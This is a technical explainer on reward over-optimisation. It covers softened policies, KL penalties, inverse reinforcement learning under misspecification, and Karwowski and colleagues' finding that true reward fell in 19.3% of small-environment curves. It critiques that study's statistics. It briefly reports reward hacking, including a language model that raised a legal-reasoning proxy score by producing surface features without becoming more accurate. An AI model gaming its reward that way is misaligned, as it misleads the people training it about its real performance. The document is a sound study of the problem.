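Adding the two lines gives (α₁ − α₂)(H₁ − H₂) ≥ 0, so H₁ is at least as large as H₂. The lower line then gives J₂ − J₁ ≥ α₂(H₁ − H₂) ≥ 0, so reducing α can't reduce the return.

More optimisation pressure never lowers a Boltzmann policy's expected return in a single decision, but it can in longer tasks. Suppose that Left gives a reward of 0.3, and Right leads to 100 buttons, one worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. At zero pressure, the policy's expected return is 0.155. At α = 0.7, it goes Right 73% of the time, because Q* is calculated as if the policy will then press the good button. It presses that button on only 4% of those occasions, so its expected return falls to 0.11. With much more pressure, it presses the good button reliably and its return rises towards 1.

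The MCE policy does worse than this at low pressure because the 100 buttons offer a large entropy bonus, but its return only rises as pressure increases. The example is extreme, and this kind of dip in a Boltzmann curve does not affect the return at full pressure. Still, a fall in true reward partway along the curve is not always caused by the proxy. An experimenter can check the cause by also plotting the proxy return.

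### Ties, rare actions and small errors

If A and B both had a proxy reward of 1.0, any mixture of them would be a best response, and the true return could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1. The outcome might depend on which action the programmer listed first. As α approaches 0, both softened methods instead split evenly between A and B, which gives a true return of 0.65.

The Boltzmann and MCE policies can break ties differently when later choices are involved. If Left and Right were both worth 0.9, the Boltzmann policy would go Left half the time at every α, while the MCE policy would go Left a third of the time. "Full pressure" would then refer to two different policies, both optimal for the proxy.

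Softening also leaves every action with a nonzero probability, including those the proxy correctly scores as bad. In the three-action example, the policy at α = 0.35 still picks C about 3% of the time. This lowers the true return only slightly because C has a true reward of 0. If the true reward of C were −10, the true return at α = 0.35 would be 0.26 instead of 0.58, and the peak would move to α = 0.17, where the policy picks C much less often. The risk of taking a bad action also builds up over long tasks. An agent with a one in a thousand chance per step of walking off a cliff has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 steps.

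Softening helps because small errors in the proxy then have small effects. Suppose the proxy reward for A were 0.89 instead of 1.0, putting B narrowly ahead. The best response would switch from A to B, and its true return would jump from 0.3 to 1. At α = 0.35, the softened policy's true return would rise only from 0.58 to 0.63.

Whether a reward error is small depends on how much it changes the action values, not the individual rewards. Errors add up over a run, so an error of 0.01 per step can shift an action value by as much as 1 when γ = 0.99. If the values of two actions shift by 1 in opposite directions, their odds at α = 0.35 change by a factor of about 300. A setting of α that limits the effect of errors in a short task may therefore do very little in a long one.

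### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of values with neural networks, so it can handle far more states than tabular value iteration. Many of its algorithms also reward randomness. Soft actor-critic, a widely used method for controlling robots, adds an entropy bonus to the reward at every step, so it optimises the maximum causal entropy (MCE) objective. Other common algorithms add the entropy of the current choice to the training objective but leave later entropy out of the return, so they keep the policy random but don't reward it for reaching states that offer more choice.

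Language-model training more often uses a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For one state, the KL divergence is Σ π log(π/π_ref). Subtracting α times this quantity from the reward and repeating the earlier derivation gives

V(s) = α log Σₐ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/α)

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/α)

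Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is soft value iteration with each action weighted by its probability under the reference policy. If the reference policy is uniform over n actions, the KL divergence equals log n minus the entropy, so applying the penalty with weight α is the same as adding an entropy bonus and subtracting α log n at each step. The subtraction doesn't change the policy when every state has n actions and the task never ends. But in the Left/Right example, it cancels the extra value of the second choice, and the policy at α = 0.5 goes Left with probability 0.55. With a KL penalty, zero optimisation pressure always gives back the reference policy.

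A good reference policy can greatly increase the true return at intermediate values of α. Suppose the reference in the three-action example picks B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each. This reference earns a true return of 0.83 before any training. At α = 0.35, the trained policy earns 0.89, compared with 0.58 under the entropy bonus. However, the penalty does not change the proxy's maximum, so as α approaches 0 the policy still moves to A and its true return falls to 0.3.

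In practice, optimisation pressure depends on the training method and the length of training as well as on α. Value iteration comes close to the exact policy for each α, whereas a neural network may be well short of it after a limited number of training steps. Two runs with the same α but different lengths can therefore apply quite different amounts of pressure.

### Running the models in reverse

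The same three formulas also help to generate proxies in inverse reinforcement learning, where a researcher infers a reward from the behaviour of a demonstrator, which can be a person or a program. This inference requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses actions. The usual models treat the demonstrator as optimal, Boltzmann-rational or MCE.

In the procedure Gleave and Toyer describe for the MCE model, the researcher starts with a guess at the reward and runs soft value iteration to find the policy it would produce. The researcher then raises the reward for actions the demonstrator takes more often than this policy does and lowers it for actions the demonstrator takes less often. These steps are repeated until the policy's occupancy measure matches the demonstrator's. This training is part of generating the proxy, and the researcher can use a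 different method to train the final policy on it.

Solving the soft value equations for the reward shows how much the behaviour reveals:

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

The researcher observes the policy π, but V can be any function of the state. The terms in V are potential shaping, so even with perfect data and the right model, the researcher can recover the reward only up to shaping. The recovered reward still gives the correct ranking of policies.

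The optimality model reveals much less. If a demonstrator always picks B, the researcher learns that B is the best action but not how A compares with C. More generally, Skalse (2025) points out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the same behaviour can have several reasons, so observing it may not be enough to tell which reward produced it.

### When the behavioural model is wrong

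No simple formula describes people accurately. Gleave and Toyer note that the entropy bonus treats a demonstrator's poor actions as random mistakes. But if a caretaker never collects cans from the top floor because he dislikes the stairs, the researcher will infer that those cans are worth little, and a robot trained on that proxy will leave them there. Skalse argues that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science, so some error in the model is unavoidable.

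Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors are harmless under two standards in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. In a later summary, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) say that the stronger standard may be more suitable when nobody can compute an optimal policy, as in most complex environments. It is also relevant to over-optimisation experiments, because most of the trained policies in them are not optimal.

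| Model the researcher assumes | Demonstrators for whom the optimal policies come out right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only those who fit the model and take every optimal action | None; the ranking is not guaranteed even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong α |
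| MCE | No simple description | A wrong α |

A wrong α does not change the ranking, as the formula for R shows. If the researcher assumes an α twice as large as the real one, the term α log π doubles, and the inferred reward is twice the true reward, plus shaping. The wrong scale does matter if the researcher then trains a softened policy on the inferred reward, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the training α.

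Assuming the wrong kind of model is more serious. In the Left/Right example, an MCE demonstrator who values Left at 1.0 and Right at 0.9 goes Right 62% of the time at α = 0.5. A researcher who assumes Boltzmann rationality with the same α will conclude that Right is worth about 0.25 more than Left. The best response to the inferred reward is to go Right, which earns 0.9 instead of 1.0. Skalse and Abate exclude MCE demonstrators from the tolerant row of the table because such demonstrators may take suboptimal actions with high probability.

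The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator values Right at 1.1 and so goes Right slightly more often than Left. A researcher who assumes MCE will attribute part of that preference to the extra choice on the right and estimate the value of Right at about 0.75. The best response to that estimate is to go Left.

The Boltzmann model's tolerance has limits too. Suppose a demonstrator with the true rewards of the three-action example picks B 60% of the time, C 25% and A 15%. The researcher will correctly infer that B is best but will wrongly rank C above A. A best response to this proxy still picks B and loses nothing, but a softened policy will pick C too often. If B later becomes unavailable, even a best response will choose C, the worst action.

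### Small errors with large effects

The researcher also has to know how strongly the demonstrator discounts the future and what the transition probabilities are. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that none of the three models guarantees the right optimal policies if either is wrong. They expected a nearly correct discount factor to still lead to a similar reward, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that it may not.

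They measure the distance between two rewards as sin(θ/2), where θ is the projected angle. They proved that for all three models, any error in the discount factor, however small, allows distances arbitrarily close to 0.5 or greater. They call rewards at a distance of 0.5 nearly orthogonal, although the formula gives an angle of 60°.

A tiny error can do this. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.98 and the researcher assumes 0.99. Under the researcher's assumption, adding 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged for any function Φ, so the data can't rule it out. With the real discount factor, only 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is harmless, which leaves an unwanted reward of 0.01Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the proxy contains a bonus of 10 for entering it. Errors in transition probabilities have the same effect. If the researcher thinks an action leads to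 two states with equal probability, adding 1,000 to the reward for reaching one and subtracting 1,000 for reaching the other appears to make no difference. If the real probabilities are 51% and 49%, the change adds 20 to the action's expected reward.

These are worst cases, because the data allow an enormous Φ but do not require one. A researcher who looks for small or simple rewards would probably avoid it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible rewards might get around some of their results, but the researcher would have to be sure that the set still contained the true reward.

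The 2024 paper has a similar result for small errors in the observed policy. If the policy changes continuously with the reward, as it does in the Boltzmann and MCE models, the model cannot guarantee that a slightly wrong policy leads to a nearly correct reward. A demonstrator who is almost indifferent illustrates why. If Left is better than Right by 0.01 and α = 0.5, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator goes Left 50.5% of the time. If Right is better by the same amount, the demonstrator goes Left 49.5% of the time. Telling these cases apart with reasonable confidence takes around 40,000 observations, and mistaking one for the other reverses the inferred ranking of Left and Right.

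Behaviour depends only on the ratio of reward to α, so a clumsy demonstrator with strong preferences can look exactly the same as one who is almost indifferent between two options. A mistake between the options loses little reward if the demonstrator is almost indifferent, but a lot if the preferences are strong.

One result is more encouraging for researchers who only want to imitate a demonstrator's performance. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the performance an MCE learner loses when its transition probabilities differ from the demonstrator's. The limit depends on the size of the difference. This is compatible with the results of Skalse and Abate, who ask whether the inferred reward captures what the demonstrator wants, because a policy can perform well in the environment where the researcher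 inferred its reward even if that reward would be a poor guide elsewhere.

Generating proxies this way involves three separate values of α. One describes how the simulated demonstrator behaves, one is the value the experimenter assumes for the demonstrator, and one sets the optimisation pressure when a new policy trains on the proxy. Changing the demonstrator's α or the assumed α changes the proxy, so an experimenter who wants to vary the pressure on a fixed proxy should change only the training α.

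## How often over-optimisation occurs in small environments

Karwowski and colleagues trained policies on random proxies in many small environments and found that the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of cases. That figure depends on what they counted as a fall and on which proxies and environments they included.

### The distance between two rewards

The projected angle θ between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. If the occupancy measures of two policies differ by d, their returns under a reward R differ by d·R. An agent can leave a state only as often as it starts or arrives there, which gives one constraint per state. With |S| states and |A| actions, this leaves |S|(|A| − 1) independent directions in which a policy's occupancies can change. Karwowski and colleagues project each reward onto these directions. The part they discard is at right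 angles to every possible d, so it adds nothing to d·R and cannot affect how policies compare.

If the angle between two projected rewards is zero, one is a positive multiple of the other, and every comparison comes out the same way under both. If the angle is not zero, let u₀ and u₁ be the projected true and proxy rewards, each scaled to length 1, and consider the direction d = u₀ − u₁:

d·u₀ = 1 − cos θ > 0

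d·u₁ = cos θ − 1 < 0

If a policy gives every action some probability, changing its occupancies slightly in this direction produces another valid policy that is better by the true reward and worse by the proxy. Any angle above zero, however small, therefore produces some disagreement. In the three-action example, where θ is 48°, moving a little probability from A to B raises the true reward and lowers the proxy.

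Without the projection, an angle can be misleading. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a task with three states: a common state, an instrumental goal and a terminal goal. The true reward and the proxy both give a large reward M at the terminal goal, but only the proxy gives M/20 at the instrumental goal. If the common state gives no reward, the angle between the two lists of rewards is less than 3°. But the best policy for the proxy is to stay at the instrumental goal forever, because an agent that goes on to the terminal goal then spends so long in the common state that its average proxy reward is less than M/20. The unprojected angle is small because M dominates both lists, even though no policy can spend much of its time at the terminal goal. After projection, the two rewards point in different directions.

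The projected angle is one of the STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics, which *STARC* (2023) introduced. A STARC metric removes the parts of each reward that cannot affect the ranking, rescales the rest, and measures the distance between the results. The Euclidean distance between two vectors of length 1 separated by an angle θ is 2 sin(θ/2), so it increases with the angle.

An older relative is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) gives the formula. EPIC first standardises each reward r:

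C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. The added terms cancel any potential shaping. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two standardised rewards. A Pearson correlation is the cosine of an angle, so this distance equals sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the rewards under EPIC's definition. In the three-action example, ρ is 0.67 and the distance is 0.41.

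EPIC doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, so a researcher can calculate it without a model of the environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* found that the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted the returns of policies trained on the learned reward, even in new environments. But EPIC also counts disagreements about impossible transitions, such as a jump from one corner of a grid to the other, so two rewards can rank all policies the same way in an environment and still have an EPIC distance above zero. The projected angle ignores impossible transitions, but Karwowski and colleagues note that the exact projection takes too much computation in environments with many states.

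### The size of a fall

In symbols, the normalised drop height (NDH) is

NDH = max over λ of J₀(π_λ) − J₀(π₁)

where J₀ is the true return on the scale from 0 to 1, and π_λ is the policy trained on the proxy at pressure λ. The softened policy in the three-action example has an NDH of 0.28.

The sign of NDH can cause confusion. In their 2023 preprint, Karwowski and colleagues subtracted in the opposite order, which makes every fall negative, but they counted falls as cases with NDH above zero. The conference version uses the formula that makes falls positive in the main text and the one that makes them negative in an appendix.

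NDH can be nonzero even when the true reward doesn't rise before it falls, although Karwowski and colleagues state otherwise. In the earlier example of reward hacking without over-optimisation, with true rewards of 0, 0.3 and 1, NDH is 0.43. A count of cases with NDH above zero can therefore include cases without over-optimisation. This experiment probably has few of them, because the recipes for random rewards tend to produce projected angles below 90°, and at those angles the true reward almost always rises at first.

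The appendix defines four alternative measures:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Simple integration | It multiplies the area under the true-reward curve before the peak by the area after it. |
| Weighted correlation-anticorrelation | It is meant to be large when the true reward rises steadily with pressure, peaks near the middle of the scale and then falls steadily. |
| Regression angle | It fits a straight line to each side of the peak and combines the steepness of the rise and the fall. |
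| Relative weighted integration | It compares the curve with that of a policy trained on the true reward, and multiplies the gap before the peak by the gap after it. |

Karwowski and colleagues calculated all five measures on 40,000 curves and found that they correlated highly, so they used NDH, the simplest. They compared only curves whose fall came after λ = 0.3. The agreement is a little surprising, because simple integration doesn't really measure a fall. A curve that stays near 0.9 throughout, with a slight peak in the middle, scores higher than one that climbs from 0 to 1 and drops back to 0. The formula for the correlation measure also appears to have a sign error, since as printed it gives zero for any curve that rises and then falls. The high correlations may reflect the curves that these environments tend to produce more than the measures.

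### The main experiment

The experiment covered four kinds of environment, one of them with two types of reward:

| Environment | Description | Stated sizes | Share of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, Terminal rewards | Grid with four moves and a "wait" action | 2×2 to 14×14 | 17% |
| Gridworld, Path rewards | The same grid with a penalty-free path | 2×2 to 14×14 | 17% |
| Cliff | Grid with a 50% chance of slipping on moves next to a cliff | 2×2 to 9×9 | 17% |
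| RandomMDP | Random transition probabilities, 2 to 4 actions, two terminal states | 2 to 512 states | 35% |
| TreeMDP | Two branches at each node; half the leaves end the run and half lead back to the root | Depth 2 to 9 | 13% |

Karwowski and colleagues combined each size with four discount factors (0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99) and five levels of sparsity. For each combination, they generated a series of ten blended proxies and trained a policy on each proxy at 27 levels of pressure, up to 0.99.

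Each of the 30,400 data points is a complete curve, so together they represent about 820,000 trained policies. Half the curves come from Boltzmann-rational training and half from maximum causal entropy (MCE) training. The published counts don't quite match the stated ranges. Cliff has as many results as Gridworld, although Cliff supposedly had only eight sizes and Gridworld had thirteen.

The true reward fell at some point in 19.3% of the curves, or about 5,900. The sizes of these falls followed a roughly exponential distribution, with small falls more common than large ones. In the other four-fifths of the curves, the true reward never dropped below an earlier level, even with training on the proxy reward as hard as the experiment allowed.

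The 30,400 curves are not independent, because the ten proxies in a run share an environment and a pair of random rewards. The number of independent draws is probably between 1,500 and 3,000, depending on whether the two training methods used the same draws. Even with 1,500, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, so repeating the experiment with the same design would probably give a similar figure. There is more uncertainty about how much the figure depends on that design.

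### What the size of the fall depends on

Several settings changed at once in the main experiment, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Karwowski and colleagues therefore ran follow-up experiments on random networks only, normally with 8 to 64 states, 2 to 16 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. In each follow-up they varied one setting and fitted a straight line to the results:

| Setting | Correlation with NDH | Average NDH on the fitted line |
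|---|---|---|
| Projected angle | 0.29 | About 0 at small angles, 0.03 at 90° |
| Sparsity | −0.09 | 0.009 with no zeros, 0.002 with nearly all zeros |
| Discount factor γ | 0.07 | 0.003 near γ = 0, 0.010 near γ = 1 |
| Number of actions | −0.06 | 0.0085 with 2 actions, 0.0070 with 16 |
| Randomness of transitions | 0.03 | Little change |
| Number of states | −0.01 | No significant change |

The averages are low partly because they include all the curves with no fall. The angle values are based on the assumption that the published fit uses radians.

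Only the angle has much of an effect. In a straight-line fit, it accounts for about 8% of the variation (the square of the correlation), and every other setting accounts for less than 1%. Falls tend to be larger when the proxy is further from the true reward, but the angle alone predicts individual cases poorly.

The fall also tends to begin at lower pressure when the angle is larger, with a correlation of −0.34 between the angle and the pressure at the peak. On the fitted line, the peak comes at about λ = 0.99 for proxies very close to the true reward and at about 0.83 for those at 90°. A designer with a good proxy can therefore usually train harder before the true reward starts to fall.

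The other correlations are weak, although some have tiny p-values. A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real relationship. With enough data, even a weak correlation has a tiny p-value. The correlation with the number of actions has a p-value below 10⁻⁸ but accounts for about 0.4% of the variation.

These p-values are probably too small as well. The captions give a sample size of 1,000, but most of the p-values fit a sample of about 10,000, as if the ten proxies in each environment were independent. With 1,000 independent points, the p-value for the number of actions would be about 0.06, which most researchers would not call significant. Karwowski and colleagues describe this effect as surprisingly significant, but their figure shows only slightly smaller falls when there are more actions.

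They also found smaller falls for short-sighted agents (those with a low discount factor) and no clear effect of the number of states. They conclude from the result for states that over-optimisation will still need attention as researchers move to more realistic tasks. That may be true, but the evidence for it here is thin, because realistic tasks differ from random networks in structure as well as size.

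The small correlations also warrant caution because the follow-up experiments disagree where their settings overlap. The line for the discount factor gives an average NDH of about 0.010 at γ = 0.9, while the line for the number of states gives about 0.027 at 36 states, even though both should describe the same sort of environment. Something other than the named setting seems to have differed between the experiments, and it had a larger effect than most of the settings in the table.

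### Boltzmann-rational and MCE training

Karwowski and colleagues found no notable difference between the two training methods in how often the true reward fell in each type of environment. The average reward lost to early stopping differed between them by at most about two percentage points.

This is useful evidence that the falls aren't specific to one softening formula. The two methods can take different paths to the proxy's maximum, as in the earlier Left/Right example, so they could have disagreed about how often the true reward peaks along the way. But they were bound to agree about the end, where both are close to a best response to the proxy and differ little except in how they break ties.

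Both methods also used value iteration with complete knowledge of the environment. A neural network that learns by trial and error has to discover which actions earn a high proxy reward, which may take a long time. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses this problem for policy gradient methods, which sample outputs from a policy and adjust it to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the initial policy has an average proxy reward of 0.3, while the best output has a proxy reward of 1 and a bad output has 0.6. The proxy ranks the two outputs correctly, but the bad one still scores above average. Training can therefore move the policy towards the bad output and stall there, which slows the improvement in true reward. Value iteration with little softening would go straight to the best output, so an experiment that uses it cannot detect this kind of harm.

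Falls could also be less common in deep reinforcement learning. If a proxy has a loophole that is hard to find, value iteration will find it because it considers every action in every state, whereas a neural network may never come across it. The agreement between the Boltzmann-rational and MCE results therefore doesn't show whether falls would be more or less common in deep reinforcement learning. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post by Karwowski and colleagues, apparently Turner again, called the training of language models "probably extremely dissimilar" from value iteration and concluded that the results don't transfer directly.

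### Why 19.3% is not a general rate

There doesn't seem to be a published replication of the experiment. A replication with different but equally reasonable choices could easily produce a different percentage.

The reported rate depends on the mix of proxies the experimenter chooses. Suppose, for illustration, that the true reward falls in 5% of cases when the angle is below 30° and in 35% of cases when it is above. An experimenter who draws half of the proxies from each group will report 20%, while one who draws 80% from the group below 30° will report 11%, with the same environments and training. The rate also depends on the mix of environments. Random networks supplied over a third of the results, and a designer working on a real task has no reason to give them that weight.

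Another choice is the maximum pressure. NDH is defined by the return at λ = 1, but the experiment stopped at 0.99. Consider a single decision with four actions:

| Action | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.999 | 1 |
| C | 0.990 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

As pressure increases, the softened policy first drops D and then gradually moves away from C. At λ = 0.99 its true return has reached 0.53 and is still rising. It peaks at about 0.58 when λ is between 0.996 and 0.997, then falls to 0.30 at full pressure. An experimenter who stopped at λ = 0.99 would miss this fall of 0.28. Stopping early is most likely to hide a fall when the proxy is close to the true reward, because the true return then tends to peak latest.

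The threshold for a fall, by contrast, raises the percentage. Karwowski and colleagues counted any NDH above zero, so a fall of 0.001 counts as much as a fall of 0.5. Some of the smallest falls may be numerical errors, since value iteration stops before its values are exact.

By a rough calculation, counting only falls larger than a tenth of the possible range could reduce the main experiment's 19.3% to about 3%. In the follow-up on discount factors, the average NDH at γ = 0.9 was about 0.01. If a fifth of those curves had a fall, the average fall was about 0.05. If the sizes of the falls were also exponentially distributed, only 14% of them were larger than 0.1. The estimate assumes the same was true in the main experiment, but the true share could be quite different because the follow-up covered only random networks.

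*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses small random environments, but its proxies are designed to make failure almost certain. The experimenters sample a policy with a true return in the bottom quarter and find the three transitions it makes most often. They then add a bonus for those transitions, large enough that the best policy for the proxy also lands in the bottom quarter. The best policies for the three resulting proxies are at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return. This is a sensible way to test a repair method, which needs flawed proxies, but the failure rate reflects how the experimenters chose those proxies. The 19.3% also depends on the experiment's design, although that design is less selective.

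*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a theoretical model in which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by maximising its proxy unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. A less capable agent in the same model can benefit from the proxy.

A policy can do badly without any fall in true reward, so 19.3% also does not measure how often a proxy causes harm. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an example from training a language model on legal reasoning. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The model learned to produce the surface features that the proxy rewarded, without becoming more accurate. Because the true reward never rose, it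 had no real peak to fall from, and a smoothed curve would have an NDH close to zero.

Without smoothing, the same run would almost certainly count as a fall, because its true reward fluctuates and the highest of many noisy measurements is nearly always above the last one. Counting every NDH above zero makes sense only when the experimenter can calculate returns almost exactly, as in these small environments. In a language-model experiment, the percentage would depend heavily on how much the experimenter smoothed the curve and how large a fall had to be to count.

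## Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall in true reward geometrically. They treat each policy as a point inside a solid with flat faces, and training as moving that point in the direction that raises the proxy reward. At first the point moves freely, and if the proxy is reasonable, the true reward rises too. When the point reaches a face, it has to move along that face, which can lower the true reward.

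### The polytope of policies

An occupancy measure is a list of numbers, so each policy corresponds to a point in space. The constraints on how often an agent can leave each state confine these points to a flat subspace. Occupancies also cannot be negative, which limits the points to a bounded region of that subspace. This region is a convex polytope, the equivalent of a polygon in any number of dimensions. On each face, some entry in the occupancy measure is zero, so a policy there never takes a certain action in a certain state.

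The corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. To prove this, we take a policy that sometimes randomises and pick a deterministic policy that uses only actions the first one also uses. From the first policy's occupancy measure, we subtract the largest multiple of the deterministic policy's occupancy measure that leaves no entry negative. At least one more entry is now zero, and the remainder, once rescaled, belongs to a policy that randomises less. Repeating this until no randomness remains shows that the original occupancy measure is a weighted average of deterministic ones, so it can't be a corner, because a corner can't be an average of other points.

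In the three-action example, the polytope is a triangle with corners "always A", "always B" and "always C". The polytopes of real tasks have far more corners. A 14×14 grid with five actions has a 784-dimensional polytope and about 10¹³⁷ deterministic policies.

Because J = η·R, each reward is a direction in this space. Return rises steadily in that direction and stays constant at right angles to it. Finding the best policy therefore means maximising a linear function over a polytope, which is a linear programme, and at least one corner always gives the maximum return.

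### Steepest ascent

Steepest ascent always moves in the available direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope, that is the direction of the projected proxy. Each unit of movement changes the true return by the length of the projected true reward times cos θ, where θ is the projected angle, so the true return rises if θ is below 90°.

When the path reaches a face, going straight on would make some occupancy negative, so the path turns and follows the projection of the proxy onto that face until it meets another face and turns again. Because the path is no longer following the proxy itself, the angle θ no longer guarantees that the true reward rises.

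In the three-action example, subtracting the averages leaves a projected proxy of (0.367, 0.267, −0.633) and a projected true reward of (−0.133, 0.567, −0.433). The angle between them is 48.2°. Starting from the centre of the triangle, where each action has probability 1/3, the path has two stretches:

| Stretch | Distance | Proxy gain per unit | True gain per unit | True return at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
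| Centre to the edge at A = 0.526, B = 0.474 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.632 |
| Along the edge to A | 0.67 | 0.07 | −0.50 | 0.300 |

The path reaches the edge when C runs out. After that, the only way to gain proxy reward is to swap B for A, which is the one comparison the proxy gets wrong.

### When a turn does harm

Whether a turn lowers the true reward depends on the face. Let β be the angle between the projected proxy and the face's outward normal, which points straight out of the polytope. The path along the face then makes an angle of 90° − β with the proxy. Since the angle between the true reward and the proxy is θ, the angle between the true reward and the path is at most 90° − β + θ. The true reward falls only if its angle with the path exceeds 90°, which requires θ > β.

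In the triangle, the normal to the edge between A and B is the direction of a reward that scores A and B equally. The angle β between the proxy and this normal is only 5.2°, so the true return cannot fall along the edge if the true reward is within 5.2° of the proxy. In the original example, the angle θ between the true reward and the proxy is 48.2°, so a fall is possible but not certain. With true rewards of 0.94, 0.12 and 0, θ would still be about 48°, but the true return would rise all the way, from 0.35 to 0.55 at the edge and then to 0.94 at A. The exact condition for a fall is cos θ < cos β cos φ, where φ is the angle between the true reward and the normal. The original example meets this condition, since the left side is 0.67 and the right side is 0.73.

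Karwowski and colleagues also prove that steepest ascent is concave, meaning that the proxy gain per unit of movement never rises along the path. If the second of two consecutive stretches had a higher gain per unit than the first, a straight line from the start of the first to the end of the second would collect the same total gain over a shorter distance, so its gain per unit would exceed that of the first stretch. Because the polytope is convex, this line lies inside it, and steepest ascent would have followed it from the start.

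A reader commenting on the online post by Karwowski and colleagues asked whether a path might slide along a face for a while and then return to moving parallel to the proxy. Concavity rules this out, because moving parallel to the proxy gives the highest possible gain per unit, and a path can't return to that rate after a slower stretch.

Concavity also explains why more optimisation pressure brings more risk. On a face, the proxy gain per unit is proportional to sin β, so as the gain shrinks, β shrinks too, and a smaller error in the proxy is enough to make the true reward fall. Late in training, the path runs almost at right angles to the proxy, so an increase in the proxy is very weak evidence that the true reward is rising. If the proxy's error is equally likely to point in any direction, the chance that a late stretch of the path lowers the true reward approaches one half, but this does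 not mean that the true reward must eventually fall.

### The optimal corner switches abruptly

A small change in the proxy can make a large difference to where the path ends. Suppose the proxy in the three-action example is replaced by a blend of the true reward and the original proxy, with weight t on the original proxy. Up to t = 0.875, B is the best action under the blend, and the path ends there with a true return of 1. Just above that value, the path reaches almost the same point on the edge, where the true return is about 0.65, but then moves towards A and ends there with a true return of 0.30. The fall in true return jumps from 0 to 0.35 when the angle between the blend and the true reward reaches 43°, then shrinks slightly as the angle grows to 48°. Jumps like this may be part of the reason the angle explained only 8% of the variation in the size of the falls.

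Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the switch with a task that has two states and two actions, so its polytope is a quadrilateral. They train MCE policies on two proxies, and the true reward falls only under the proxy whose optimal policy is at a different corner from the true reward's. In their reward tables, the harmless proxy is the midpoint between the true reward and the harmful proxy, so it is closer to the true reward than the harmful proxy is. They describe it as further away, which looks like a slip. In the first state, the true reward scores the first action 0.058 below the second, while the harmless proxy scores it 0.052 above and the harmful proxy 0.160 above. The harmless proxy's error is apparently too small to change the optimal policy.

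Their three-state example shows several turns. In each of the first two states, one action usually stays put and the other usually moves to the other state. The third state is a trap that the agent can never leave. There the true reward prefers the first action by 0.229, while the most distant proxy prefers the second by 0.020. Their tables are enough to work out the path of steepest ascent for that proxy, starting from the random policy:

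| Stretch ends when the agent | Proxy gain per unit | True return at the end |
|---|---|---|
| never tries to stay in state 2 | 0.106 | 2.12 |
| never tries to leave state 1 | 0.092 | 2.24 |
| always takes the second action in state 3 | 0.014 | 1.96 |

The true return starts at 1.67, so both early stretches raise it. Steepest ascent acts on the proxy's mistake mostly at the end, because the mistake involves a tiny difference in proxy reward. The true return then falls by about 0.15 on the normalised scale. If the distant reward makes up less than about 92% of a blended proxy, the best policy is the same as for the true reward, and the path ends at a true return of 2.73.

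A change in the optimal corner is necessary for over-optimisation, because a path that ends at the true reward's best corner ends at the maximum true return. Karwowski and colleagues write that over-optimisation must occur precisely when the optimal corner changes, but the change isn't always sufficient. With proxy rewards of 1, 0 and 0.1 and true rewards of 0.99, 1 and 0, A is optimal under the proxy and B under the true reward, yet the true return rises from 0.66 to 0.99 without falling.

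### Softened training follows a different path

The policies in the main experiment did not follow steepest ascent. Karwowski and colleagues say that MCE and Boltzmann-rational training approximate it, but they give no measure of how closely. The exact calculation seems more feasible than they thought. They considered it infeasible because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, but a program can find the steepest direction from the faces alone. There is at most one face per state and action, or 980 in a 14×14 grid, and standard software can solve a quadratic programme of that size.

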